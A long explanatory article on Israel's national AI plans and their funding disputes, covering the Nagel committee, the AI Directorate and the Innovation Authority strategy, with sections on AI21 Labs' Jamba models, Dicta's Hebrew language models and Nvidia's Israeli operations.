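# AI model developers in Israel and the Israel Innovation Authority

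## Israel's public AI bodies and three views of what the country should build

Israel has about ten million people, and high-tech produces roughly 17% of its GDP and more than half of its exports. The Israel Innovation Authority's *Strengthening the Global Leadership of Israeli High-Tech in the Age of AI* (2026) counts more than 400 multinational companies with research centres in the country. Only a handful of Israeli organisations train large AI models. Since 2018, Israeli governments have received a series of national AI plans, each with a different cost, and officials and researchers still disagree about what the country should build.

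The argument is mostly about foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model that is among the most capable at a given time. Both kinds run on GPUs, the processors that do most of the world's AI computing. A developer who cannot afford to train a model from scratch can start with one that has open weights, meaning that its maker has published the learned parameters for others to run, study and retrain. The developer can then give it continued pretraining, which is further training on new text such as Hebrew. Israeli officials also speak of a sovereign model, which the state can keep using and changing without a foreign company's consent. Domestic capacity is broader and covers the people, computers, models and legal powers that Israel could use without a foreign owner's permission.

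AI21 Labs, which the Stanford computer scientist Yoav Shoham co-founded, has trained and sold its own language models. Dicta, a non-profit centre, makes language tools and models for Hebrew. Decart, a younger company that works on AI-generated video, was heading for a takeover by the American developer Anthropic in August 2026, according to Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan*. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI processors, plans to double its Israeli workforce to about 10,000. Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, operates Israel's national supercomputer. Safe Superintelligence, an American company that former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has an office in Tel Aviv.

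The Israel Innovation Authority funds civilian technology research and development. It also belongs to the TELEM Forum, where state bodies pool money for large research infrastructure. The other members are the Defence Ministry's research directorate, the Planning and Budgeting Committee for higher education, and the ministries of finance and of innovation. TELEM launched the National AI Program in 2021. The State Comptroller of Israel's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that the forum is voluntary and has no budgetary authority. The newer National AI Directorate, in the Prime Minister's Office, now writes the national plans. On 12 October 2025, Benjamin Netanyahu, then prime minister, appointed Erez Askal, a retired brigadier general from military intelligence, to head it. Askal got 120 million new Israeli shekels (NIS) and 20 posts to set it up, according to The Jerusalem Post's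 *Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns*.

### The plans and the money

In May 2018, on Netanyahu's instruction, the National Security Council appointed people to draw up the first plan. Isaac Ben-Israel and Eviatar Matania, who had earlier written a similar plan for cybersecurity, led the work with the help of hundreds of volunteer experts. They proposed spending NIS 10 billion. Netanyahu had a draft by May 2019, but a run of elections followed, and the report was published only in September 2020. The Comptroller found that no authorised government forum ever discussed it.

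TELEM had meanwhile asked Orna Berry, a former government chief scientist and Google Israel executive, to lead a committee of its own. In December 2020 she recommended spending NIS 5 billion. The government funded her plan in two stages, with about NIS 550 million in August 2021 for the years to 2023 and up to NIS 500 million more in February 2023. The total, roughly NIS 1 billion, was a fifth of what Berry had recommended and a tenth of the amount in the plan before hers.

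The second instalment of this funding was meant for 2023 to 2026, but TELEM's members did not sign the agreement to spend it until September 2024. The Israel Innovation Authority (2024) announced the second phase that month, which was to end in 2027, and promised a National AI Research Institute.

The Comptroller published his audit two months later. By the end of 2023 the responsible bodies had committed NIS 220 million of the first NIS 550 million, or 40%, and part of that existed only as signed agreements. Computing did worst, with NIS 30 million committed out of 270 million. The Planning and Budgeting Committee had awarded about 50 scholarships, compared with the roughly 1,000 Berry had wanted. Hebrew and Arabic language processing did best, with NIS 138 million committed out of 180 million. On these figures, it accounted for more than three-fifths of the money committed in the first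 phase.

The audit also noted that Israel had fallen in international rankings, from 5th in 2019 to 9th in 2024 in the Tortoise Global AI Index, and from 20th in 2020 to 30th in 2023 in Oxford Insights' index of government readiness. The Comptroller blamed this partly on the government's failure to approve and run a broad plan. Tortoise's 2024 sub-scores fit that explanation, since Israel did well on people and research but came 32nd for government strategy and 65th for operating environment.

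Some of the delayed money has since paid for equipment and grants. By April 2026 the Innovation Authority could cite a supercomputer with about 4,000 Nvidia B200 processors and scholarships for hundreds of research students, and it had itself invested more than $250 million in companies.

### Sovereignty

The next committee asked for 25 times the funding that earlier governments had approved. Jacob Nagel, a retired brigadier general and former head of the National Security Council, chaired it. Its members were mostly former army and intelligence officers, along with two computer science professors. Globes' *Draft national AI plan calls for spending NIS 25b* reports that the Innovation Authority took part only in consultations.

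The committee argued that whoever leads in AI will shape the geopolitical and economic order of the near future, and that Israel was falling behind. Its August 2025 report, quoted in Sobelman and Genkin's *Recommendations of the Nagel Committee* (2025), concluded that "leadership in artificial intelligence is not a strategic option but an existential necessity". The committee proposed spending NIS 25 billion over five years. About NIS 18 billion of it would buy and run a state-owned supercomputer with some 60,000 GPUs by the end of 2029, for use by at least 50 research groups and 100 companies. The committee also wanted a national language model, tax incentives for AI workers and investors, and NIS 400 million a year to recruit researchers from abroad.

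The committee said the state should own the computer to ensure continuity of operation and protect sensitive data. Supporters added that Israeli companies should not depend on foreign countries for training, and that a sovereign model would prevent leaks. Opponents replied that the 4,000-processor machine then on order would be more than enough, since many companies would rent cloud computing for training anyway. Days before publication, the draft put the cost of a server farm at NIS 8.5 billion, less than half the later figure, and the Finance Ministry had done no staff work on how to fund it.

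The Directorate inherited this debate. Globes put its funding for 2026 at NIS 3 billion, against the NIS 5 billion a year that Nagel's plan implied. JNS's *Israel approves national AI plan to become technology powerhouse* reported that the government approved its National Program on 16 June 2026, with a goal of 100,000 processing units, a national quantum computer, a national AI institute, and new efforts in training, cybersecurity and public services. Netanyahu launched the program in public that August (Israel National News, *Netanyahu launches national AI program*, 2026). Askal then presented more modest measures, including 30 hours of AI lessons a year for 8th and 9th graders and a drive to bring home 100 scientists, three of whom had agreed to come, but no itemised budget.

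The 100,000 target is larger than Nagel's but less specific about ownership. Nagel wanted the state to own the processors. The government's summary of the June decision, which Israel National News published, gives a national target but does not specify who would own them. By August, Globes reported, officials seemed willing to buy only a few thousand more for government and universities and to encourage private companies to buy the rest.

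Askal made the case for sovereignty most directly at a Tel Aviv University conference on 9 November 2026. He argued that AI will run electricity, water and healthcare within five to seven years, and that a state that has handed this work to foreign companies could lose control of basic services during a geopolitical crisis. Whoever controls the AI "will control the switch of states", he said, as quoted in i24NEWS's *Israel's AI chief* (2026). He accepted that Israel would have to work with the dominant foreign producers, but wanted it to keep control of the systems inside its critical infrastructure.

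That worry is serious, but it doesn't justify everything in the plans. To keep hospitals and power stations going through a cut-off, Israel would need good models that it can run on machines it controls, and running a finished model takes far less computing than training one. A place among the world's top five, which Nagel's committee also wanted, seems unlikely to help in such a crisis. Israel would also still get its processors from Nvidia, and Nagel's committee itself did not think the country could be self-sufficient.

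### Specialisation

Two months before the June decision, the Innovation Authority published a draft strategy for comment that takes the opposite approach. The Authority wrote that Israel "cannot, and should not, compete with great powers by imitating them". It expects the United States to stay ahead in large models and China in industrial deployment, and it wants Israeli companies to lead where skill and speed matter more than size.

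The argument rests on the claim that the profit in AI is moving from models to applications. By the Authority's account, most of the value until 2023 lay in training foundation models, which took enormous capital. It then shifted to refining models and running them cheaply, and since 2025 it has been moving to applications, meaning products that combine a model with expert knowledge and private data. The Authority cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2025. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, the gap between first and tenth place shrank from 11.9% to 5.4% in a year. The lead of closed commercial models over open-weight ones shrank from 8% to 1.7%. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024. On this argument, Israel gains little by making its own models if models are becoming a cheap commodity.

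These figures are weaker support than they look, partly because they are old for such a fast-moving field. The 280-fold fall is in the price of a fixed level of ability, so it shows that older models become cheap, not that a newcomer could afford to match today's best. The top ten models could also be nearly equal while all belonging to American or Chinese companies, which is what troubles Askal.

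The strategy has four pillars, each with targets for five years:

| Pillar | Goal | Five-year targets |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Lead in AI products for sectors where Israel is already strong, such as cybersecurity, fintech and digital health | More than 10 AI-native companies worth over $1 billion; a place in the world's top five for AI applications and for AI venture capital |
| AI enablers | Supply the AI industry with chips, networks, data-centre security and similar technology | 10 new chip-design startups; 15 companies with annual revenues of $50 million; 5 multinationals expanding their infrastructure research in Israel |
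| Technology | Reach the front rank in physical AI, meaning systems that understand and act in the physical world | A top-ten place for research citations; one Israeli company among the world's top three; 10 companies supplying core parts of technology giants' flagship products; 5 companies worth over $1 billion |
| Geopolitics | Secure chips, advanced models and research partners through alliances | Top-tier status under US export rules; partnerships with at least three allied countries; a part in writing AI governance standards |

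The Authority's position is closer to the Directorate's than the slogans suggest. The Authority also asks for affordable computing for training and local machines to run models on. Its concern is how the high-tech industry keeps its place, while Askal's is how the state keeps its services running. A government could follow the Authority's advice for companies and still want its own model for hospitals.

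The three views conflict over how far Israel should trust the United States. The Authority's fourth pillar depends on Pax Silica, a US-led agreement on AI supply chains that Israel signed in December 2025 as one of seven founding members. If a future US administration restricted access, Israel would lose most of that pillar.

### Status without a shown benefit

In November 2025, Ariel Sobelman and Michael Genkin wrote a critique of the Nagel report for the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), an Israeli research institute. They chose that report because the Directorate did not yet have its own plan. Nagel's committee had envisioned AI driving growth, making public services more efficient, and improving security and welfare. Sobelman and Genkin asked which of the committee's goals serve that vision. They saw three of the seven strategic goals and two of the seven measurable objectives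 as status symbols: a top-five place in the Tortoise index, a climb of about ten places in the Oxford Insights index, and the 60,000-processor state computer.

Sobelman and Genkin's case against the rankings is the strongest part of their paper. The Tortoise index doesn't adjust for a country's population or the size of its economy, and it gives heavy weight to measures such as the number of LinkedIn profiles that list AI expertise. The Oxford Insights and Stanford indices both showed Israel improving in 2024, but Sobelman and Genkin traced the whole improvement to a mistake. The compilers had treated a paper on policy principles by two ministries as an officially adopted national policy. Because of this error, Israel passed Nagel's Oxford target before his committee finished its work. A government can therefore rise in the rankings by publishing documents it may never carry out, while opening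 more public databases would do citizens some good but would not change its Tortoise or Oxford rank.

This weakens the Comptroller's use of the same rankings as a sign of decline. It also takes some shine off the recovery that the Israel Innovation Authority reports for 2025, when Israel rose to seventh in Tortoise overall. The country's rank for government strategy jumped from 32nd to 14th in the same year, and strategy is the component that new plans and new offices affect most directly. (Sobelman and Genkin had expected Israel's Tortoise place to keep falling unless it spent out of proportion to its size, so on that point they were wrong, at least for a year.)

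They accept much of the case for the computer. They estimate that 60,000 processors would rank it about 20th among the world's AI supercomputers in 2027, which is roughly where earlier committees had aimed, and INSS had recommended at least 40,000. But they reject one huge machine managed by the government. The cost of training hardware doubles about every nine months, so NIS 18 billion would not keep the computer in 20th place beyond 2028. Most of Nagel's vision calls for running models, and a smaller system could do that. Companies, alone or with partners, have built nearly all the large models of this decade, and universities have built only a few. In Israel, even much smaller computing budgets had taken years to produce a working machine, and by then the money bought too little.

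Sobelman and Genkin want the government to count all the processors in the country and raise the total by the most efficient means, just as it relies on many power stations for electricity and would never spend its whole budget on one. Universities would run their own AI centre, with state vouchers to fill gaps. The government would keep a modest centre for sensitive data. American companies would build data centres in Israel with local partners, and if a partner withdrew, local technicians could keep the site running. Much of the proposal depends on that last claim, but Sobelman and Genkin give no example of it happening.

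The complaint that Nagel had offered no cost-benefit analysis also appeared in Calcalist's *60,000 GPUs and global talent*. The committee did write in its report that the plan would cost 0.25% of GDP and repay itself "many times over". The percentage is correct only for a single year's share, about NIS 5 billion in an economy of some NIS 2 trillion, and no published calculation supports the repayment claim. People who knew the committee's work defended it to Globes as a forum for open and creative thinking, with the orderly process to come later. That defence would be fair for a brainstorm, but the report named a sum and a date. The critics Sobelman and Genkin ask whether the expected value of the investment exceeds its cost, but they don't work this out for Nagel's plan or their own.

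### Who is in charge

The government set up the Directorate without clearly removing any responsibilities from the older bodies. The overlap is clearest in quantum computing. The Innovation Authority has run a national quantum plan for years, and the government had confirmed its lead in the field. The Authority had called for proposals for an Israeli quantum computer by 2029, with NIS 100 million for 2026. The Directorate still published its own quantum tender, with no budget, and a senior figure in the field told Globes that the confusion was "embarrassing potential foreign partners". Officials in the Finance Ministry's budget department similarly complained that both TELEM and the Directorate were making policy on buying processors.

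Ziv Katzir, the director of the National AI Program, had resigned by August 2026. So had Shoham of AI21, who chaired the program's scientific advisory committee, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *National Program for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Globes mentions the resignations just after describing how TELEM fell out with Netanyahu and Finance Ministry officials, but doesn't say why either person resigned, so any link to the Directorate's rise is a guess.

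On 9 November 2026 the Directorate launched the National Institute for Impact Oriented AI. Its job is to get existing AI into use across nine national challenges, including health, ageing and education, by taking on 10 to 14 missions a year. This work does not require an Israeli foundation model, and despite its name the institute has little in common with the research institute that TELEM had promised in 2024. Early missions cover fourth-grade mathematics, traffic on Highway 6 and a patient's first meeting with a doctor. Askal wants five of the first ten missions to reach implementation within a year.

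The institute opened during a change of government. After Israel voted in late October, 67 members of the Knesset, the parliament, recommended Gadi Eisenkot for prime minister (Azulay, 2026, *After meeting Netanyahu, Herzog to task Eisenkot with forming government*). Eisenkot told the president on 6 December that he had formed a government, with a confidence vote still to come (Globes, 2026, *Eisenkot tells President Herzog he has formed a gov't*). Netanyahu had promised to make the entrepreneur Oren Dobronsky AI minister if he formed the next government (Walla, 2026, *נתניהו הבטיח לדוברונסקי את תפקיד שר ה-AI בממשלה הבאה*), so that offer lapsed. In the coalition talks, one party asked to move the National Digital Agency to the Communications Ministry (גלעד [Gilad], 2026, *לקראת ההסכם הקואליציוני*), but no comparable proposal for the Directorate had surfaced by early December. The precedents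 are discouraging for Askal, because changes of government contributed to the failure of the 2018 plan and another stalled a program that the Innovation Ministry had launched in 2022.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement depends on checkable facts, the first being whether Israeli developers can keep up with foreign ones. A sovereign model is worth its price only if someone in Israel can build one good enough for ministries and hospitals to use, and keep improving it as foreign models improve. If AI21, Dicta and their successors can do that, perhaps by retraining open-weight models, they could carry out Askal's plan. Otherwise, the Authority's advice to concentrate on applications looks much stronger.

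The proposals also differ on ownership. Sobelman and Genkin would count every processor on Israeli soil, whoever owns it, and the 100,000 target seems to allow the same. Nagel's committee insisted on a state-owned machine. The right choice depends on what a foreign owner, or that owner's government, could switch off.

The last question is whether AI safety work needs either an Israeli-built model or an Israeli-owned computer. All three camps mention safety or security, usually as one item on a longer list, but none has worked out what a safety researcher in Israel would need to start.

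## AI21 Labs and Dicta: whether Israeli developers can keep up

AI21 Labs spent nine years training its own language models and trying to build a business on them. Dicta takes models trained by foreign companies and trains them further in Hebrew. Either approach could in principle produce the national language model that Nagel's committee asked for. By the end of 2026, AI21 had stopped selling models, while Dicta had a Hebrew model that outperformed some larger foreign models on several tasks.

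### AI21's models

Yoav Shoham, the entrepreneur Ori Goshen and Amnon Shashua, who also founded the driver-assistance company Mobileye, started AI21 in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Their first product, Wordtune, helped people improve their writing. In 2021 the company trained its Jurassic series. The largest model had 178 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, according to *AI21 Labs* in labindex, an anonymous directory. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion, so AI21 was then working at about the same scale as the leaders.

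AI21's next family of models, Jamba, was designed to process long documents with fewer computing resources. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the usual design, the transformer, every layer compares each new token with all the earlier ones, a process called attention. To avoid repeating calculations, the computer stores some numbers for every earlier token in every layer. This stored data grows with the text, and for a very long document it can exceed the processor's available memory.

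Jamba's designers replaced most of the attention layers with Mamba layers, a kind of state-space layer. A Mamba layer keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it with each token, so it needs no more memory after a thousand pages than after ten. But the summary can't hold every name and number in a long text. The remaining attention layers make up for this because they still have access to the exact words.

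Suppose a model has 32 layers and stores 4 kilobytes per token in each attention layer. A text of 256,000 tokens, Jamba's limit, would take up about 33 gigabytes of memory if all 32 layers used attention, but about 4 gigabytes if only four did.

Jamba also uses a mixture of experts. Some layers contain several alternative networks, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. According to AI21, Jamba Large 1.6 uses 94 billion of its 398 billion parameters for each token, and Jamba Mini 1.6 uses 12 billion of 52 billion. This cuts computation by roughly three-quarters but doesn't reduce the memory the parameters take up, since the next token may need any of the experts. At one byte per parameter, Jamba Large's parameters alone take up about 400 gigabytes.

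The design did what AI21 wanted. *Long Context Gets Up to Speed* reported that Jamba 1.5 generated text faster than the transformers of its day, especially when the input was long. The newest family is Jamba2, whose Mini version came out in January 2026. European Open Source AI Index's *Jamba* lists published weights for it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change them, but no training data. Few people seem to have taken up the offer. In April 2026 AI21's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, showed about 1,600 recent downloads of Jamba2 Mini and nearly 14,000 of the much older Jamba Mini 1.5. (Customers who reach Jamba through a cloud service don't appear in these counts.)

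### How AI21 stopped selling models

In 2023 investors valued AI21 at $1.4 billion. Calcalist reported a round of $155 million that August and another $53 million in November, with Google, Nvidia and Intel Capital among the backers. By December 2025 the company was looking for a buyer at more than $2 billion, according to Globes' *After raising $700m, AI21 Labs looks for exit*, and Nvidia was one of the companies in the talks.

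Shashua confirmed in a January interview with Bloomberg that AI21 had talked to Nvidia and others. AI21 then said it had never discussed an acquisition with Nvidia. Globes' *AI21 Labs denies Nvidia acquisition talks* drew attention to the word "acquisition". Large technology companies had begun hiring a startup's staff and licensing its product instead of buying the company, and AI21's denial did not rule out such a deal.

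No deal with Nvidia followed. Reports of talks with Nebius emerged in April. Calcalist's *Nebius in talks to acquire AI21 after Nvidia deal falls through* presented the talks as a sign that few companies could still afford to compete in developing frontier models. On 18 May, AI21 announced it would lay off 110 of its 180 employees.

Accounts differ on what remained of AI21 after the layoffs. Calcalist's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers* reported that AI21 was halting development of Jamba, and that Nebius was paying tens of millions of dollars for the engineering team and would move it to Nebius's Tel Aviv offices. AI21 denied having sold the company and described a commercial partnership in which Nebius would add Maestro, AI21's system for managing AI agents, to its cloud services. Globes' *Shashua’s AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees* reported that AI21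 would stop selling models but that its remaining staff would keep improving the underlying algorithms. Both newspapers may be describing the same decision, since a company can keep working on its models for its own use without planning another release.

In July Shashua told the company that he was leaving it and its board. In November Shoham and Goshen gave an interview to Gilad of Globes, who counted four changes in the company's business focus. They called the split with Shashua healthy, discussed their mistakes, and presented a new product that Nvidia supports.

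AI21 probably raised about $336 million, though reports of the total differ. Calcalist's *Amnon Shashua to leave AI21 after nine years* gives that figure. A Hebrew report of the same departure, *אחרי פיטורים של יותר מ-60% מהעובדים* (אורבך, 2026), gives $636 million, and Globes wrote in December of almost $700 million. אורבך's total is exactly $300 million higher than Calcalist's because it counts as completed an investment of that size that AI21 discussed with Nvidia and Google in 2025. But Globes reported in January that the investment had been agreed but not completed, and Calcalist wrote in May that the money never materialised.

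AI21 looks less extravagant and more underfunded beside Cohere, a Canadian company of about the same age that also sells models to businesses and has raised more than $2 billion. Calcalist put AI21's annual revenue below $50 million for several years, while Cohere had reached a yearly rate of about $200 million and Mistral, a French developer, about $400 million. The newspaper blamed high running costs, a small home market and a lack of focus, since AI21 was selling both a consumer writing tool and models for companies. Globes emphasised the cost of keeping up, which it put at billions of dollars a year for processors and data centres.

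Shoham gives reliability as the reason for the change. In Calcalist's *Both the utopia and apocalypse scenarios ignore AI's limitations*, he says that business customers won't trust a system that is right only 95% of the time, so a language model is necessary but not sufficient. AI21 built Maestro to deal with this. The software estimates the cost and chance of success of each combination of models and tools, then runs simulations to choose one. Maestro brings AI21 close to the Innovation Authority's case for applications. However, AI21 made the change after its models had failed to sell, and contracts worth tens of millions of dollars don't yet show that the new business will do better.

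AI21's history is good evidence that Israel can't expect the market to supply a sovereign model. It is weaker evidence against a state-funded model, because a ministry wouldn't have to win customers from OpenAI. But the ministry would have to keep funding the model, and the National AI Program's entire budget of about NIS 1 billion (some $270 million at the 2023 exchange rate) was less than AI21 raised.

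The state could run Jamba2 on its own machines indefinitely, whatever happened to AI21, but the model would go out of date unless someone retrained it. The knowledge in Jamba 1.6, for example, stops at 5 March 2024. To keep such a model useful, Israel would need people who know how to train it, and AI21 now employs far fewer of them.

### Why Hebrew is hard for language models

The Jerusalem-based DICTA, in full the Israel Center for Text Analysis, works on a language that causes trouble for models in several ways.

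Hebrew writers attach "and", "in" and "the" to the front of the word that follows, so *uvabayit*, "and in the house", is a single word. They also usually leave out the vowels. The three letters of *sefer*, "book", can also spell "barber" or "he counted", and the reader has to work out which from the sentence.

Tokenisation, which splits text into the units a model processes, makes this worse. Developers build a model's list of tokens from the most common letter sequences in its training text. If little of that text is Hebrew, the list contains few Hebrew words, and the software splits common ones into many fragments. A Hebrew paragraph then takes more computation to process than an English one of similar length and uses more of the model's input limit. In *Dicta-LM 3.0*, Shmidman, Shmidman and colleagues (2026) describe checking how compactly each candidate model encoded Hebrew before choosing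 which to adapt.

There is also too little Hebrew text. Leading developers train on trillions of tokens, while the Dicta team ended up with about 100 billion tokens of Hebrew after processing more than 150 terabytes of raw web data, scanning books itself and persuading companies to hand over internal text.

*Introducing DictaLM* (2023) describes Dicta's first large model, a 7-billion-parameter model trained mostly on Hebrew-centred text. For the third generation, Dicta used continued pretraining because training from scratch on trillions of tokens would have been very expensive.

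### Dicta-LM 3.0

The new family comes in three sizes, each built on a different company's open-weight model. The scores are averages over a set of Hebrew tests, before and after Dicta's training.

| Dicta-LM 3.0 size | Starting model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 billion parameters | Mistral Small 3.1 (France) | 66.0 | 72.5 |
| 12 billion | Nvidia Nemotron Nano V2 (United States) | 53.7 | 66.5 |
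| 1.7 billion | Qwen3 (China) | 43.3 | 51.5 |

Around 65% of the Hebrew text came from the web and 17% from social media. News, legal texts and transcripts, including the Knesset's, made up 9%, and most of the rest was books and scholarship. The team mixed in 30 billion tokens of English to keep the models from losing what they had already learned. It first trained them on passages of 4,096 tokens, then on another 18 billion tokens in passages of about 65,000, so that they could handle long documents.

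The largest model improved most in its knowledge of Israel, where its score rose from 58.5 to 82.7. Its question-answering score fell slightly. Its average on three English tests also fell slightly, from 76.1 to 74.8.

At this point the models could only continue a text. To make them answer questions, the team trained them on conversations, aiming for half in Hebrew and half in English. It used its own new base model to translate most of the Hebrew conversations from English, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b to write the reasoning examples. The team then gave the versions that answer directly preference training, which pushes a model towards the better of two answers to the same question. It trained two of the versions that reason before answering by reinforcement learning on 46,000 tasks that a program can mark, including mathematics, grammatical analysis and nikud, the vowel marks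 that Hebrew writers normally omit.

Shmidman and colleagues compared the finished 24-billion-parameter reasoning model with three foreign open-weight models, two of them somewhat larger and one almost three times its size:

| Model | Summaries | Translation | Pronoun puzzles | Israeli trivia | Vowel marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dicta-LM 3.0 24B | 56.9 | 30.1 | 78.1 | 60.1 | 86.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 44.5 | 26.7 | 79.9 | 45.5 | 60.2 |
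| Aya Expanse 32B (Cohere) | 29.5 | 17.1 | 80.6 | 53.8 | 45.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 37.8 | 19.3 | 83.5 | 60.1 | 4.1 |

The first two columns compare each model with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed Google model from 2025, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. A score of 50 means a draw. Dicta's model did slightly better than Gemini at summarising Hebrew and clearly worse at translating into it. These are good results for a small non-profit, but Dicta designed the test suite, and another language model marked two of the five tasks. The large lead on vowel marks is also partly due to reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for that task, though on different sentences.

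Dicta's 12-billion-parameter model gives more reason for doubt. Google's general-purpose Gemma 3 12B beat it at summaries (39.5 to 33.3), translation (16.5 to 13.5) and pronoun puzzles, and practically tied with it on trivia. Dicta's model was well ahead only on vowel marks. So on most of these tasks, training Nvidia's model on 100 billion tokens of Hebrew brought it to about the level Google's had reached without that training. Adaptation clearly improves a model, but the result depends heavily on the starting model, and a better general model can eliminate the advantage.

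Dicta calls its models sovereign, which is a fair description of the existing ones. It has published their weights under a permissive licence, so Israeli ministries could run and retrain them without foreign permission. But the next generation would again depend on foreign companies. Dicta trained the current models mostly on 80 H200 processors in Nvidia's cloud, using Nvidia's software and regular advice from its engineers. If Mistral, Nvidia and Alibaba, the maker of Qwen, stopped publishing weights, Dicta could keep training old models on new Hebrew text but would no longer benefit from improvements made abroad.

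Dicta didn't build on Jamba, even though an Israeli company had published it, and the paper doesn't discuss why. Like Jamba, the Nvidia model that Dicta adapted is a hybrid with state-space layers, which Dicta values for the same efficiency on long texts that AI21 wanted.

Dicta's experience also supports Sobelman and Genkin's objection to the 60,000-processor state computer. A government that mainly wants AI that works well in Hebrew can make considerable progress with 80 processors and a good foreign model. Training a competitive model from scratch would take far more processors, and the government would then face the yearly costs that AI21 could not keep up with.

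### Public money for Hebrew and Arabic

In September 2023 the Innovation Authority announced about NIS 30 million for 17 projects on Hebrew and Arabic language technology. Wrobel reported at the time, in *Israel allocates NIS 30m to fund projects for AI applications*, that industry leaders had been warning for months that Israel would fall behind in AI without a long-term plan and cheap computing.

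The average grant was under NIS 2 million, and most recipients planned something much narrower than a foundation model. The Israel Innovation Authority's *Next step in Artificial Intelligence applications in Hebrew and Arabic* lists Sheba Hospital, which was to train a clinical language model on more than 100 million medical records, and the health provider Clalit, which was to build a database of medical images with written interpretations. It also lists two projects by Amos Azaria of Ariel University. One was to detect when Hebrew models invent answers, and the other was to use translation to let people question English-trained models in Hebrew, so that some users wouldn't need a Hebrew model if the method worked well enough.

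Neither Dicta nor AI21 appears on the list, but one grant went to Amir David Nissan HaCohen and a colleague for a model to support chatbots and document search. HaCohen is very probably Amir DN Cohen of the company OriginAI, who co-wrote the paper on Dicta-LM 3.0, Israel's best-documented Hebrew model. In it, Shmidman and colleagues also thank the Defence Ministry's research directorate and the national program for Hebrew and Arabic for "invaluable contributions", but don't say whether these were money, data or something else. They credit Nvidia, an American company, with the computing power.

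By the Comptroller's count, the state had committed NIS 138 million to Hebrew and Arabic by the end of 2023. These 17 grants could account for at most about a fifth of that. They were far too small to build a national model, but they make more sense as support for particular users, such as hospitals. A small clinical model can run on a hospital's own computers, which would meet part of Askal's concern about a foreign cut-off at very little cost.

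### Shashua's second attempt

Some of AI21's staff have moved to doubleAI, including Yoav Levine, now one of its senior researchers. Shashua founded the company in late 2023 with Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Mobileye's chief technology officer. Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* (2026) reports that it has raised over $220 million, most recently at a $1 billion valuation with Nvidia among the investors. In June doubleAI used its own code generator to make one of Nvidia's main software libraries 3.5 times faster. In the autumn it solved a 38-year-old problem about the longest path through a network, then launched its first commercial product, a language model that writes more efficient code for graphics processors.

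This is the kind of company the Innovation Authority hopes for, because it sells to the AI industry instead of competing with the largest developers for ordinary customers. But it is still young, and AI21 also had a billion-dollar valuation and Nvidia's money at a similar stage of the boom. Its success would do little to help a hospital that had lost access to foreign AI. Dicta's largest model is a more promising starting point for that, provided that someone pays to keep it current.

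## Nvidia, Nebius and Safe Superintelligence: capacity owned from abroad

Dicta trained its Hebrew models in Nvidia's cloud, and foreign companies also own the two best-known AI computers in Israel. Whether such facilities count as domestic capacity depends on who may use them, what people do there and what Israel would keep if the owner left.

### Nvidia's computer and its engineers

Nvidia built its Israeli supercomputer, Israel-1, mainly to test its own products. It announced the machine in May 2023 together with Spectrum-X, a set of switches and network cards for AI data centres, and called Israel-1 a "blueprint and testbed" for this network. When hundreds of GPUs train one model, they exchange results after every step, so one congested link can delay them all. Spectrum-X routes data around busy links and slows the senders when queues build up.

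Half of Israel-1 was running by November 2023. CTech's *Nvidia's Israel-1 supercomputer up and running two months ahead of schedule* reported that Nvidia had opened it to its own research teams and "select partners". The full system has 2,048 H100 processors in 256 servers, according to Dell Technologies' *Israel-1 System*. Nvidia's *Accelerating AI Storage* describes a test in which the Israel-1 team measured how fast groups of 40 to 800 GPUs could read and write stored data over an ordinary network, then repeated the measurements with Spectrum-X's traffic controls switched on. Transfers were faster with the controls on for every group size.

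There is little sign that a broad range of Israeli companies have created AI with Israel-1, as Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had promised. In 2024, when Israel-1 was already running, the Innovation Authority's chief executive, Dror Bin, said that Israelis who wanted to train a large model had to buy time in the cloud because no local data centre had enough GPUs (quoted in Digital Watch's *Israel to build new supercomputer for industry and academia*). He evidently didn't count Israel-1 as available. Dicta uses Nvidia's cloud, including for the smaller bilingual model in *NeoDictaBERT* (2025), but on H200 processors, which are newer than Israel-1's, so that work probably ran somewhere else.

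The TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers ranked Israel-1 66th in November 2026, down from 34th two years earlier. The ranking understates its size, because Nvidia used only 936 of the system's GPUs for the test. AIwire's *Nvidia Shows Renewed Interest in Top500 List, but Not for GPUs* (2024) explains that Nvidia entered to win credibility for its network.

Few Israelis outside Nvidia rely on its Israel-1 computer, so switching it off would matter far less than losing the company's engineers in Israel. Nvidia's networking business grew out of Mellanox, an Israeli company it bought in 2020, and brought in $8.2 billion in one quarter of 2025, according to Techtime's *Israel-Built Ethernet Puts Nvidia at the Center of the AI Infrastructure Overhaul*. United with Israel lists five parts of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest computing platform, that the company's Israeli teams developed or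 designed, including the Vera processor and several networking chips.

This work fits the Innovation Authority's plan to make Israel a supplier to the AI industry. It does less for Askal's plan, because designing network chips is a different skill from training language models and Israel can't manufacture the GPUs. It gives Nvidia a strong reason to stay, but the American government could still restrict exports.

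Nvidia has more than 5,000 employees in Israel and is planning a campus for up to 10,000 in the northern town of Kiryat Tivon. The Innovation Authority gives the campus's size as 180,000 square metres, but Israel National News, reporting Nvidia's official announcement, gives up to 160,000. The larger number probably comes from Nvidia's original search for land with building rights of 80,000 to 180,000 square metres, reported in CTech's *Nvidia doubles down on Israel with multi-billion dollar mega campus*. Nvidia expects to start building in 2027 and move in from 2031.

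Calcalist reported that the Israel Land Authority, a government agency, had approved the site for Nvidia's campus near Haifa without a competitive tender and at a discount. If planners reject the zoning, Nvidia can return the land and get back what it paid, minus usage fees, according to Ynet's *Nvidia set to build major new tech campus near Haifa*.

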